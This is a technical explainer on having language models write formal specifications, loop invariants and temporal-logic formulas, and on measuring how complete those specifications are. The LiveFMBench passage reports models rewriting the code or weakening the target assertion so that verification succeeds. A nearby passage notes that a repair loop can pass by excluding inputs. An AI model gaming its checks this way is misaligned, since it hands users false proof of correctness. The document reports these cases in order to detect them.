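# Writing formal specifications with language models and measuring how complete they are

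## What a formal specification says and what it means for one to be complete

A formal specification states, in a language with exact logical rules, what a program must do. Because the rules are exact, a tool called a verifier can try to prove that the program meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

For decades, writing the proof took the most work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C whose proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof language Isabelle. Language models now write proofs, and they also write specifications from existing code or plain-language descriptions. Kleppmann expected writing the specification to become the hard part as proofs became automatic, because someone still has to know whether the proved properties are the ones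 that matter.

A specification may be incomplete even when a system has been verified against it. IronFleet, a distributed system, was verified against a specification that did not require it to carry out each request exactly once, although its code did so. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts how other researchers switched off the code that filters out repeated requests and found that the system still passed verification.

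### Contracts, assertions, invariants and temporal properties

The commonest kind of specification is the contract of a single function. It consists of a precondition, which must hold of the inputs before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must hold of the result afterwards. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a contract for a function that returns the largest number in a list looks like this:

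```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> m >= a[k]
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines together are the postcondition that the result `m` is in the list and is at least as large as the element at every position `k`.

An assertion is a condition that must hold at one point in the code. After a loop that goes through the list `a` with a counter `i`, the line `assert i == |a|` means that the loop has reached the end. Python and Java also have assertions, but there the program evaluates them as it runs, on its current values. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had models write postconditions as runtime assertions.

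A loop needs an invariant, a property that holds at every pass. For the maximum it is "`m` is the largest of the first `i` elements". The verifier checks that this holds on entry and that one more pass preserves it, so it never has to know how many passes there will be. When `i` equals the length of the list, the invariant has become the postcondition. Loop invariants are scaffolding for the proof. A caller of the function never sees them, and a precise invariant does nothing to repair a loose contract. There can be a lot of scaffolding: in the 1,006 verified Rust programs that Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected, the median specification has 26 lines and the median proof 94, and the median program has 12 loop invariants. (The word also covers a property of every reachable state of a system, such as "no two passengers hold the same seat".)

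Contracts suit functions that take an input, return a result and stop. A server runs indefinitely, and its requirements concern the order of events, which temporal logic can express. "Every request is eventually answered" becomes `G (request -> F answer)`, where `G` means "at every moment" and `F` means "now or at some later moment". Such a formula describes whole sequences of states instead of pairs of input and output. It can be just as loose as a contract. For example, a server that continually sends answers satisfies this formula even if the answers don't correspond to any request.

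### What a verifier proves

A Hoare triple, written {Pre} C {Post} and named after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, is the claim that the code C, started on any input that satisfies the precondition, ends with a result that satisfies the postcondition. Definitions differ on whether the code must also stop. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contracts for the Rust verifier Verus, requires only that the result be right if the code terminates. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write Dafny contracts, includes termination in the triple. Dafny also proves termination, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked.

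The verifier turns the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula false. If the solver shows that no such values exist for any formula, the verifier accepts the code. If it does not, the code may still satisfy the contract, because the solver may have stopped without reaching an answer. In an example from Silva and colleagues, the contract implied that two lists agreed at every position, but Dafny could not prove that the lists were equal without a hint. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a failed proof as a failed attempt, not as evidence of a fault.

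When a verifier accepts a program, it has shown only that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!", as the Dafny guide notes. Code whose contract requires nothing therefore passes easily.

A loose contract also limits what can be proved about other functions. When one function calls another, the verifier reasons about the call using only the called function's contract. Huang and colleagues describe a function that returns the maximum of an array, with a contract that guarantees only that the result is no smaller than any element. When verifying a caller, the verifier cannot prove that the result comes from the array, although it always does.

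### Correct and complete postconditions

We can define a good postcondition precisely using two sets. Suppose for now that the precondition admits exactly the valid inputs. Let R be the set of pairs (x, y) where x is a valid input and y is an output the user would accept for x. Let S be the set of pairs (x, y) where x is a valid input and the specification permits y as an output for x.

- The postcondition is **correct** if R ⊆ S: it accepts every right output.
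- The postcondition is **complete** if S ⊆ R: it rejects every wrong output.

Let B be the set of pairs that the code actually produces. If the verifier accepts the code, then B ⊆ S, but this alone doesn't relate B to R. If the postcondition is also complete, then B ⊆ S ⊆ R, and everything the code produces is something the user wanted. A successful proof is therefore a reason to trust the code only if the postcondition is complete. Correctness matters because without it the verifier rejects good programs.

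For the task "return the maximum of a non-empty list", the only correct output on the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] is 5. Here are four postconditions, each with a wrong output that it permits and a wrong program that satisfies it on every non-empty list.

| Postcondition | Wrong output permitted | Wrong program that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| true | −7, or any other number | Return 0 |
| The result is at least every element | 100 | Add up the absolute values of the elements |
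| The result is an element of the list | 3 | Return the first element |
| The result is an element of the list and at least every element | None | None |

All four postconditions are correct, since the true maximum satisfies each of them, but only the last is complete. Suppose that m and n both satisfy it for the same list. Then n is in the list, so m ≥ n, and m is in the list, so n ≥ m. Hence m = n, so the last postcondition permits only the maximum. A correct program satisfies all four, so running the verifier on that program cannot distinguish them.

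The version that only bounds the result from above is an easy mistake, perhaps because it reads like the dictionary definition of a maximum. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found it in a contract that human reviewers had labelled strong, which was meant to specify the largest difference between any two elements of a list. Wang and colleagues show a generated contract for the shortest list in a collection that fixes the length of the result but does not require the result to belong to the collection. For {[1, 2], [3]}, it therefore permits [9].

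Neither correctness nor completeness means much alone, because a trivial postcondition can satisfy either one. For example, `true` is always correct, and `false` is always complete because it permits no output. No terminating program can satisfy `false` on a valid input.

A complete specification can permit more than one output. For the task "find the elements that two arrays share", [4, 5] and [5, 4] may both be acceptable. R then contains both, and a specification that permits both can be complete. Silva and colleagues use a related notion that does not depend on R. They call a specification strong if it permits exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. A precise contract for the minimum is strong in this sense even if the user wanted the maximum, in which case it is no use to them. A correct postcondition that permits a single output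 for each input is also complete, because that output must be the right one.

### Preconditions that are too strong or too weak

A precondition can also be wrong, by being too strong or too weak. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses the task of removing the element at index k from an array of n elements, with indices starting at 0. The right precondition is k < n. The condition k < n − 1 is too strong because it excludes the last element, which is a valid choice. The condition k < n + 1 is too weak because it allows k = n, where there is no element to remove.

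A precondition that is too strong makes a specification less complete, even when the postcondition is perfect. A contract permits output y on input x whenever Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y) holds. If the precondition excludes x, the implication holds for every y, so the code may return anything. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model-written contract that the verifier accepted even though its precondition was too strong and its postcondition too weak. The function should swap the case of a letter and leave other characters alone. The precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+", and the postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so "a" may become "Q".

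A precondition that is too weak leads to false alarms. *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025) gives an example in which a model wrote a postcondition for "largest prime factor" but no precondition. The documentation assumes that the input is greater than 1 and not prime, and the verifier CrossHair reported a bug at n = 1 in a correct implementation. The set S does not expose this defect because it contains only valid inputs, so whether a precondition is too weak must be judged separately.

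### What stands in for the intended behaviour

All of these definitions refer to R, which exists only in the head of whoever wants the program, often in unfinished form. Endres and colleagues give the example of a function that removes duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the documentation is compatible with both [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the 2, and [1, 3, 4], which keeps none. The programmer meant the second. Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that, in general, only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Every practical measure of completeness therefore replaces R with something a computer can read.

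Relative to the **existing code**, a specification is complete if it permits exactly what the program does (S = B). Huang and colleagues explicitly adopt this definition and say that they do not infer any intention absent from the code. Their program for finding the maximum returns −1 on an empty array, so they count the precondition "the array is not empty" as too strong, though it would be correct for someone who asked for the maximum of a non-empty list. If the code has a bug, a specification that is complete by this definition requires the buggy behavior.

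A test suite supplies a finite sample of R, and altered outputs supply a sample of what lies outside it. In his 2024 paper, Lahiri counts a postcondition as correct if it accepts every tested pair, and scores its completeness as the share of altered outputs that it rejects. These checks miss behaviour that no test reaches, and the tests themselves can be wrong, as with one in his dataset that gave the cube of 5 as 25. Related measures alter the program instead of the output. Zhang and Zhai (2026) use one in *POSTCONDBENCH* and call it a proxy for completeness, not a definitive measure.

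A reference specification written by an expert covers all inputs, which no test suite can do. We can compare a generated specification with it by checking whether each implies the other. Comparing their wording is not enough because, as Zhang and Zhai point out, the same property can be written in many equivalent ways. The expert's specification may also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues screened 762 reference contracts, picked out 61 for review and labelled 36 of those as probably defective.

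### Why "sound" and "complete" change places

These papers use the same words for opposite properties. The table shows what each paper calls the four properties one might want a contract to have. A dash means that the paper does not name the property. Some entries for preconditions follow from a definition of the whole contract.

| | Postcondition accepts every right output | Postcondition rejects every wrong output | Precondition admits every valid input | Precondition excludes every invalid input |
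|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahiri (2024) | correct, sound | complete | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues | sound | complete | complete | – |
| Xie and colleagues | sound | complete | complete | sound |
| Richter and Wehrheim | sound | complete | complete | sound |
| Ye and colleagues | complete | sound | sound | complete |
| Wang and colleagues | complete | sound | sound | complete |
| Misu and colleagues | correct | complete | correct | complete |

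Part of the disagreement comes from two opposite uses of "sound". One treats a specification as an alarm, which is sound if it never flags a correct program. This fits the usage of Xie and of Richter and Wehrheim. The other treats a specification as a description of acceptable programs, which is sound if every program that satisfies it is correct. Ye and colleagues reason this way, which explains why their terms reverse direction between preconditions and postconditions. A stricter postcondition and a looser precondition both push towards "sound", because fewer programs qualify when the specification demands more of the output or requires the program to handle more inputs.

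Misu and colleagues judge each clause separately, calling it correct if it accepts what it should and complete if it rejects what it should not accept. A precondition that is complete in this sense may still reject valid inputs, which would make it incomplete under Xie and colleagues' definition, so a completeness score for preconditions can't be interpreted without knowing which definition it uses.

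From here on, a postcondition is "correct" if R ⊆ S and "complete" if S ⊆ R. A precondition is "too strong" if it excludes valid inputs and "too weak" if it admits invalid ones, whatever words the original paper used. A specification as a whole counts as complete only if its postcondition is complete and its precondition excludes no valid input.

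## Generating contracts, assertions and loop invariants with a language model

Tools that write specifications automatically are older than language models. Houdini and Daikon, two well-known examples, start from expert-written templates such as "variable, operator, variable" and fill them in with every name and operator that fits. For a function with integer inputs `x` and `y`, they generate candidates such as `x > y`, `x < y`, `result >= 0` and `result <= 0`. Houdini passes these candidates to a verifier and removes the ones that fail, until the verifier accepts the rest. Daikon checks them against recorded runs of the program, so the remaining candidates hold for those runs but may not hold for others.

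Neither tool can express anything that its templates leave out. In *SpecGen*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried both on a Java method that looks for two numbers in an array with a given sum and returns their positions. The tools produced only trivial postconditions, such as that the array exists and that the positions are not negative. A language model can write the most important postcondition, that the numbers at those positions add up to the target, but it also writes clauses that are false or syntactically invalid. The newer systems therefore replace the templates with a model and keep the verifier as a filter.

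### The generate-check-repair loop

Most of these systems follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The user chooses a source: existing code, a plain-language description, or both. Often there is also a target, an assertion that the finished annotations must help to prove.
2. The system gives the model instructions, a few programs that already have specifications, and the new program.
3. The verifier checks the model's answer, first for grammar and types and then by attempting the proof.
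4. If something fails, the system sends the error message back to the model.
5. The model repairs the specification, or the system itself deletes or edits the failed clauses.
6. The loop stops when the verifier accepts everything or when a fixed number of rounds has run out.

Some repairs change only how a contract is written, while others reduce the range of inputs it covers. *KBSPEC* (Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a Java method that returns the difference between the largest and smallest elements of an array. A model wrote its postcondition with `\max` and `\min`, operators in the Java specification language JML that the verifier OpenJML does not fully support. Rewriting the condition with `\forall` fixes this. Another method in the paper adds up integers, and the sum can grow too large for a Java `int`, so the proof fails until the precondition limits the inputs. The narrower contract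 is fine if the user never meant the method to handle such large values, but a model could also get past a failed proof by excluding inputs that the user cares about, and the verifier would accept that too.

Wang and Sun's own system stores documentation and lessons from earlier repairs, and adds the relevant entries to the prompt. They report that this raised pass rates by 14 to 32% over earlier methods. *AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) changes the repair step instead. When a cheap model runs out of repair rounds, a stronger one receives its last failed specification and the error message.

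### SpecGen, AutoSpec and SpecSyn

SpecGen, from 2024, runs the loop as a conversation, returning one error per round with written advice for the most common kinds of failure. If the conversation ends without success, a second phase makes small edits to the failed clauses, which Ma and colleagues had noticed were often very close to correct, and searches for a combination that verifies. They call this mutation, though it changes the specification rather than the program. SpecGen produced specifications that the verifier accepted for 279 of 385 Java programs, compared with 98 for Houdini. However, the search accepts any combination that verifies, so it can return a clause that is weaker than the correct one.

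*Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoSpec, which breaks a C program into parts and annotates them in ACSL, a language that the verifier Frama-C checks. AutoSpec builds a graph of which functions call which, with each loop as an additional node. It works from the bottom up, so that a function's contract is ready before the model works on its callers. In the paper's bubble-sort example, the order is the `swap` function, the inner loop, the outer loop, the `bubbleSort` function, and finally an assertion in the main program that the array is in ascending order. At each place the model proposes clauses, and AutoSpec drops those that the verifier refutes. It repeats this until the proof succeeds or five rounds have passed. AutoSpec succeeded on 199 of 251 programs.

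Both systems aim for specifications that the verifier accepts. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), designed for larger C programs, also tries to make the specification stronger. It splits the program as AutoSpec does, but keeps mutually recursive functions together and has a model write a plain-language plan for each segment. Then it runs the usual loop. Once it has clauses that verify, it makes mutants, which are copies of the code with a small change, and discards those that a compiler shows to be equivalent to the original. If the specification also verifies on a mutant, it doesn't capture the difference between the mutant and the original. SpecSyn shows the model one such mutant and asks for a clause that does. It stops when at least 75% of the mutants fail verification, or after five rounds.

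This count may overstate how complete a specification is. SpecSyn treats a mutant as killed whenever some clause fails to verify on it, and that clause may be a loop invariant that no longer fits the altered code. A mutant can therefore count as killed even if the contract is loose.

With GPT-5, SpecSyn generated clauses that covered 76% of the reference clauses for 50 C files averaging 456 lines. Coverage was 63% without refinement, but the authors attribute the difference to the repair rounds as well as the mutants. Three doctoral students wrote the reference specifications from the code and revised them until Frama-C accepted them. The 76% therefore measures how closely the output follows what the code does, which may differ from what its users wanted.

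In a second test, SpecSyn's annotations were enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 target properties, including 560 of the 608 that the students took from documentation and test suites. OpenAI's general coding agent Codex, which had access to Frama-C but none of SpecSyn's machinery, proved 883 of the 1,421, and AutoSpec proved 259. So the machinery helps, but a capable agent with a verifier can prove about 86% as many properties without it. SpecSyn is also slow, taking almost two hours and 350 verifier calls per file.

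Human readers noticed little difference in strength. When 17 students rated how well specifications for 14 functions captured the intended behaviour, SpecGen scored 3.9 out of 5, SpecSyn 4.1 and the reference specifications 4.0. These differences were not significant. In the main test with GPT-5, however, SpecGen's output had covered only 60% of the reference clauses. The sample of functions is small, but the result suggests that a specification can look right to a trained reader and still leave a good deal out.

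### Why invariants are easier to check than postconditions

The verifier must check that a loop invariant holds on entry and after each pass, and it must be able to derive from the invariant the condition Q that has to be true when the loop ends. An invariant that is too strong will be false on entry or after some pass, and one that is too weak will not imply Q. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a loop writes a zero into each of ten array positions. The model's invariant required only that the array have ten elements, which is true throughout but doesn't establish that all ten are zero at the end. The invariant must also include the condition that the first `i` elements are already zero.

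An invariant can be true at every pass and still fail verification, because the verifier assumes nothing else about the variables that the loop changes. Suppose `x` and `y` start at 0, and each pass adds `y` to `x` and then 1 to `y`. Then `x >= 0` is always true, but the verifier can't prove that a pass preserves it until the invariant also includes `y >= 0`.

The verifier thus tests an invariant strictly, but only against Q. It cannot check whether Q is what the user wanted, and if Q is `true`, the invariant `true` is enough. The contract for Wen and colleagues' bubble sort, for example, requires only that the array end up in ascending order, so a function that overwrites the whole array with zeros would satisfy it. The invariants are strong enough for the proof because the final assertion requires only ascending order. A contract for sorting must also require that the array keep its elements.

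This affects how to interpret success rates. Letting a model try thirty times and keeping whatever verifies is harmless if someone has fixed Q in advance. But if the model also writes Q, repeated attempts favour contracts that are easy to prove, including those that require almost nothing of the program.

### How often models succeed, and where they fail

*LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 630 annotated C programs, 360 of them from a 2025 verification competition. The model is given an assertion and must write annotations that let Frama-C prove it. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best of the 15 open-weight models tested, succeeded on the first attempt for 35% of the older programs and 16% of the newer ones. With 32 attempts per program, it succeeded at least once for 90% and 48%, respectively.

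These figures exclude outputs in which the model changed the code or the assertion, which happened often when models returned the whole program with annotations. In one case, the assertion required every element of an array to be zero, and the model rewrote it so that some elements could be one. Xu and colleagues therefore check that the code is unchanged and that every original assertion is still there. This check lowered the measured success rates by about 20% on average. Anyone who runs such a loop needs the same check, because the verifier receives only the model's version of the program and can't compare it with the original.

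Returning the verifier's errors to the model helped more than starting again. With AutoSpec and DeepSeek-V3.2, five rounds of repair solved 58% of the newer programs, while five separate runs solved 26%. For most models, verifier feedback alone did better than the full AutoSpec procedure, which also splits the program into parts, perhaps because a model working on one part misses how it connects to the others. In SpecSyn's tests, however, removing decomposition hurt results more than removing any other component. Program length could explain the disagreement, since SpecSyn's files average 456 lines, whereas the programs it took from the same competition series average 28.

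Errors in loop invariants were the most common kind in LiveFMBench, and models more often left out a needed clause than added an unnecessary one. But Xu and colleagues classified errors by comparing the text of each clause with a reference, so an invariant that means the same as the reference but is written differently can count as one missing clause and one extra clause. They also report average counts per file, so kinds of clause that programs need in large numbers will tend to rank first.

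Fan and colleagues diagnosed failures by hand and got a different result. Their verifier, VeriFast, uses separation logic, which tracks the pieces of memory that each part of a program may access. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o 303 C functions in three versions, with one attempt each and no repair. VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results overall, but only 11.4% for functions whose main difficulty was a loop. In the failures they examined, invariants accounted for 3.6% of the errors. Nearly half of the errors concerned instructions for when VeriFast should unfold or refold a description of memory. Only 6% of all errors were logical, and the rest were syntax or type errors, or reasonable annotations that were not enough for VeriFast. Repeatedly returning the error messages to the model could probably remove many of these, so the 31.4% reflects unaided first attempts by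 models from 2024 and 2025 more than what a full system can do.

Generated contracts were weaker than intended more often when the input described the behaviour in English (114 of 909) than when it already contained a formal contract (2 of 1,818). The human reviewers disagreed with one another in more than 275 cases, mostly over whether a contract matched the English.

### Code as the source

A model that sees only the code can describe only what the code does, bugs included. Yet this is the source that gives the highest pass rates, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, found with 500 correct C solutions to programming-contest problems. They asked GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro for ACSL specifications. Frama-C accepted 23% of those written from the code alone, 18% of those written from code and requirement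 together, and 9% of those written from the requirement and the function's signature. (Zhang and Zhai also compare code and text as sources, for postconditions.)

One of their examples shows why the higher rate does not mean better specifications. The task is to count the cells in a diamond shape that starts as one cell and grows by a ring at each step. The code returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition that the result equals 2n(n − 1) + 1, which Frama-C proved at once. Frama-C would have proved a wrong formula just as quickly if it had appeared in both the code and the postcondition. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it defined the count step by step, with c(1) = 1 and c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1). The two definitions agree, but proving this takes induction, which Frama-C could not do automatically, so the specification written independently of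 the code went unproved.

### A description as the source

A description doesn't contain the code's bugs, but the model has to fill in whatever the description leaves unspecified. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models write specifications from descriptions, without requiring a proof. The model writes a precondition and a postcondition as Python functions, which the benchmark runs on test cases. A specification passes only if it accepts every valid case and rejects every invalid one. Because nothing has to be proved, the model doesn't need to write invariants or other proof aids, and a weak prover can't cause a failure.

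GPT-5-mini had the highest pass rate, 47.0%, on 2,494 self-contained problems. Its specifications accepted all the valid cases in 82% of problems but rejected all the invalid ones in only 60%. Nearly every model's specifications were likewise more often too permissive than too strict. Chen and colleagues analysed two models' failures and found that about half concerned the types and ranges of values.

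The benchmark also has 500 real issues from large Python projects, for which the model sees the issue and the relevant code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best pass rate here, at 20.2%. Its specifications were more often too strict than too weak, the reverse of the pattern on the benchmark's other problems. They rejected the faulty behaviour in 57% of issues but accepted all the valid behaviour in only 37%. Even the 57% doesn't show that the specifications were good, since the specification `false` would also reject the faulty behaviour. The same model can fix 77% of these issues, but a fix only has to behave correctly on the tests, while a specification must also distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect.

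### When the requirement and the code disagree

A user often has both a requirement and some code, and wants to know whether they match. Wang and colleagues tested this too, with 903 incorrect solutions that people had submitted to the contests. The three models received the requirement and the faulty code, but were not told that the code was wrong. A good specification should make verification of these programs fail.

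| Outcome | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 | 979 |
| Proof fails, specification fits the requirement | 222 | 235 | 219 | 676 |
| Proof fails, specification does not fit the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 | 368 |
| Proof fails, specification could not be classified | 82 | 303 | 116 | 501 |
| Proof succeeds, specification misled by the code | 48 | 27 | 36 | 111 |
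| Proof succeeds, specification merely weak | 35 | 6 | 33 | 74 |

Frama-C therefore accepted a wrong program in 185 cases. In 111 of them the specification followed the code's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to exclude the mistake. The total is more certain than the split, because Wang and colleagues classified the specifications by running them as runtime checks on the faulty code. A specification that the code provably satisfies should accept the code's outputs whether it followed the mistake or was too weak to exclude it. Their hand-labelled sample also contained more specifications that followed the mistake (48) than weak ones (27).

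Wrong programs passed verification mostly where proofs are easy. For programs without branches or loops, 60 of 210 valid specifications let the wrong code pass, compared with 5 of 424 for programs with nested loops. With the same inputs, the models got only 6 of 516 correct nested-loop programs through the verifier, so the low pass rate for wrong ones is little evidence that models specify nested loops better.

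How strongly Frama-C's acceptance indicates that a program is correct depends on the model. With GPT-5.5, Frama-C accepted 25% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the wrong ones, so acceptance was about seven times as likely for a correct program. With GPT-5.4-mini, it accepted 15% and 9%, which makes acceptance weak evidence. HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the program's states in plain language and then gives a verdict, recognised correct code much more often. On a subset of the programs, with GPT-5.5, it approved 88% of the correct ones and 6% of the wrong ones, though its approval is not a proof. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which probably lowered the results for specifications. In LiveFMBench, extended reasoning raised one small model's first-attempt success on the older programs from 6% to 27%.

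The usual rule of repairing a specification until the verifier accepts it makes matters worse when the code is wrong. Wrong code cannot verify against a complete specification, so the repair loop can finish only with an incomplete one. Wang and colleagues instead had the model first work out the contract from the requirement alone, and let a second model end the repairs even if the proof still failed. Across all three models, the number of specifications that fitted the requirement and exposed the faulty code rose from 676 to 799 out of 2,709 with this method. With GPT-5.5, however, the number peaked after one round of repair and then fell, because further rounds turned some good specifications into bad ones.

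## Generating temporal-logic specifications and models of whole systems

The earlier formula for "every request is eventually answered", `G (request -> F answer)`, belongs to linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula describes a trace, an endless sequence of steps at each of which certain basic statements are true or false. Besides `G` ("always"), `F` ("eventually") and the usual "and" (`&`), "or" (`|`), "not" (`!`) and "if ... then" (`->`), LTL has two more main operators:

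- `X p` ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- `p U q` ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

The operator `U` ("until") is stricter than the English word. "The door stays locked until someone enters the code" doesn't imply that anyone will ever enter it, but `locked U code` requires that someone eventually does. The formula `(locked U code) | G locked` also allows the door to stay locked forever.

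### Translating one sentence

For *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked five experts for sentences that would be hard for a language model to translate into LTL. One sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." "Whenever" requires a `G` around the whole formula, because without it the formula would constrain only the first step. The phrase "in the next two steps" is ambiguous. The expert meant "now or at the next step", which is `G (a -> (b | X b))`. The language model produced `G (a -> X X b)`, which means "two steps later". Another reader might read it as "at both of the next two steps", which is `G (a -> (X b & X X b))`.

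Suppose that a holds only at step 0. The readings then give different verdicts on the same trace:

| b holds at | Now or at the next step | Two steps later | Both of the next two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Step 2 only | violated | satisfied | violated |
| Steps 1 and 2 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

All three formulas are valid LTL, and a test that happens to use the last trace can't tell them apart.

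Cosler and colleagues' tool lets the user correct such a translation without rewriting the formula. Along with the formula, the language model returns a list that pairs fragments of the sentence with pieces of logic, for example "b must hold in the next two steps" with `X X b`. The user edits, adds or deletes pairs, and the tool includes the corrected list in the next prompt. Here the user only needs to replace `X X b` with `b | X b`. In another case, the language model translated "whenever a holds, b holds as well" as `G (a & b)`, which requires a to hold forever. Changing the translation of the sentence's second half to `-> b` fixed the formula.

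With Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, the first translation matched the writer's meaning for 16 of the 36 sentences, and 31 matched after at most three rounds of correction. The researchers made the corrections themselves and could compare the result with the expert's formula, so a user who is less sure of the intended meaning, or can't read LTL, would probably do worse.

### How accurate translations are now

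Newer language models do better, though scores depend heavily on the test. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct formulas at random, added rewritten versions of some, and described each in English four ways. They counted a translation as right only if exactly the same traces satisfy it and the original formula, which the program Spot can decide. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 69% of the time and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer and more deeply nested.

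Some of the errors were in the English descriptions. Other language models had written three of the four, and people reviewed any of these on which every tested model failed. They rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The formulas also nest temporal operators up to nine deep, which few real requirements are likely to do.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, used 15 requirements from seven real software documents instead. They collected 450 formulas from six language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged them by hand, and concluded that general-purpose models are becoming usable for a first draft. However, they accepted any formula that fitted the text, while Cosler and colleagues accepted only formulas that matched what the writer meant. The stricter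 standard is closer to what a user needs, because a formula can fit an ambiguous sentence and still express the wrong requirement.

A formula can also pass every automatic sanity check and be wrong. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86% of a specialised translator's outputs were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 28% of all outputs were equivalent to the intended formula. At least two thirds of the formulas that passed the checks were therefore wrong. The task was harder than Bayat and colleagues' because the translator had to work out from context what the basic statements referred to, instead of using placeholders such as `a`. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) also reports a severe drop in accuracy when translators have to do this. Its benchmark includes example traces that the right formula should accept or reject. A user can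 also test a formula on a few short traces like those in the table, which are easier to judge than the formula.

The same problems arise in hardware design. Engineers often write circuit requirements as SystemVerilog Assertions. Cosler and colleagues note that this language builds on LTL, and each step is a tick of the circuit's clock. The expert's reading of the example becomes `a |-> ##[0:1] b`, and the language model's becomes `a |-> ##2 b`. If the circuit raises b at both of the next two ticks, both assertions will pass in simulation, and the mistake will appear only when someone changes the timing.

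### Models of whole systems in TLA+

For a distributed database or the locks in an operating system, a few formulas are not enough, because a tool also needs a description of the system to check them against. Engineers often write both in TLA+, a specification language that includes LTL. One part of a TLA+ specification is a model of the system, with variables, starting values and "actions" that change the variables. The other part is a set of properties. For a lock that several threads share, one action and one property might look like this:

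```
Acquire(t) ==
  /\ pc[t] = "waiting"
  /\ lock = FALSE
  /\ lock' = TRUE
  /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "holding"]

MutualExclusion ==
  \A s, t \in Threads :
    (pc[s] = "holding" /\ pc[t] = "holding") => s = t
```

A waiting thread `t` may take the lock if the lock is free. A prime marks a variable's value after the step. The property is an invariant that no two threads hold the lock at once. A program called TLC explores every state the model can reach with, say, three threads. If a state violates the invariant, TLC prints the steps that led to it.

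The TLA+ model describes what the code does, and the properties describe what it should do. Either can be wrong. If the model doesn't match the code, TLC checks a different system from the one the code implements.

### SysMoBench

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write the TLA+ model from real code. Its eleven systems range from 175 to 5,360 lines. Four are from Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust: three locks and a buffer. Another four are distributed systems: Etcd's and Redis's versions of the Raft protocol, Xline's replication protocol, and ZooKeeper's leader election. Raft keeps identical logs on several servers even if some crash. A compiler generated the code of the remaining three systems.

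The instructions list which actions to model and which details to omit. The benchmark also supplies the properties, so it doesn't test whether a language model can think of them. It scores each answer at four levels:

| Level | Check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A parser reads the TLA+ | 100% if the whole file parses, otherwise at most 50%, based on the actions that parse separately |
| Runtime | TLC runs the model | Share of the model's actions that run without error |
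| Conformance | TLC compares the model with logs from the running system | Share of the code's actions that the model reproduces without a mismatch |
| Properties | TLC checks the supplied properties | Share of the properties that hold |

The last two levels apply only to answers that pass the first two. A language model matches the names in each answer to those in the logs and properties. The researchers inspected these matches and found them correct.

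In 2025, all four language models tested reached 80 to 100% conformance on the simplest lock. Given the code of Etcd's Raft implementation, only Claude Sonnet 4 produced TLA+ that parsed, and its conformance was 8%. An agent that translated the code statement by statement raised this to 15%.

In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, the operating-systems group of the computing society ACM, the team reported tests of newer language models. Their syntax scores were near perfect, but they averaged only about 46% for conformance and 41% for properties. The best score for properties was 81%, from Gemini 3.1. The conformance figures may not be strictly comparable with those from 2025, because the team now checks each logged step separately.

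The team began to suspect the cause when it asked Claude for a specification of Etcd's Raft code. The result parsed, ran in TLC and looked polished, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, with almost nothing specific to Etcd. Claude had probably seen that text in training. Anyone who knows Raft could easily approve such a specification, because it describes the protocol correctly even though it doesn't describe Etcd's code.

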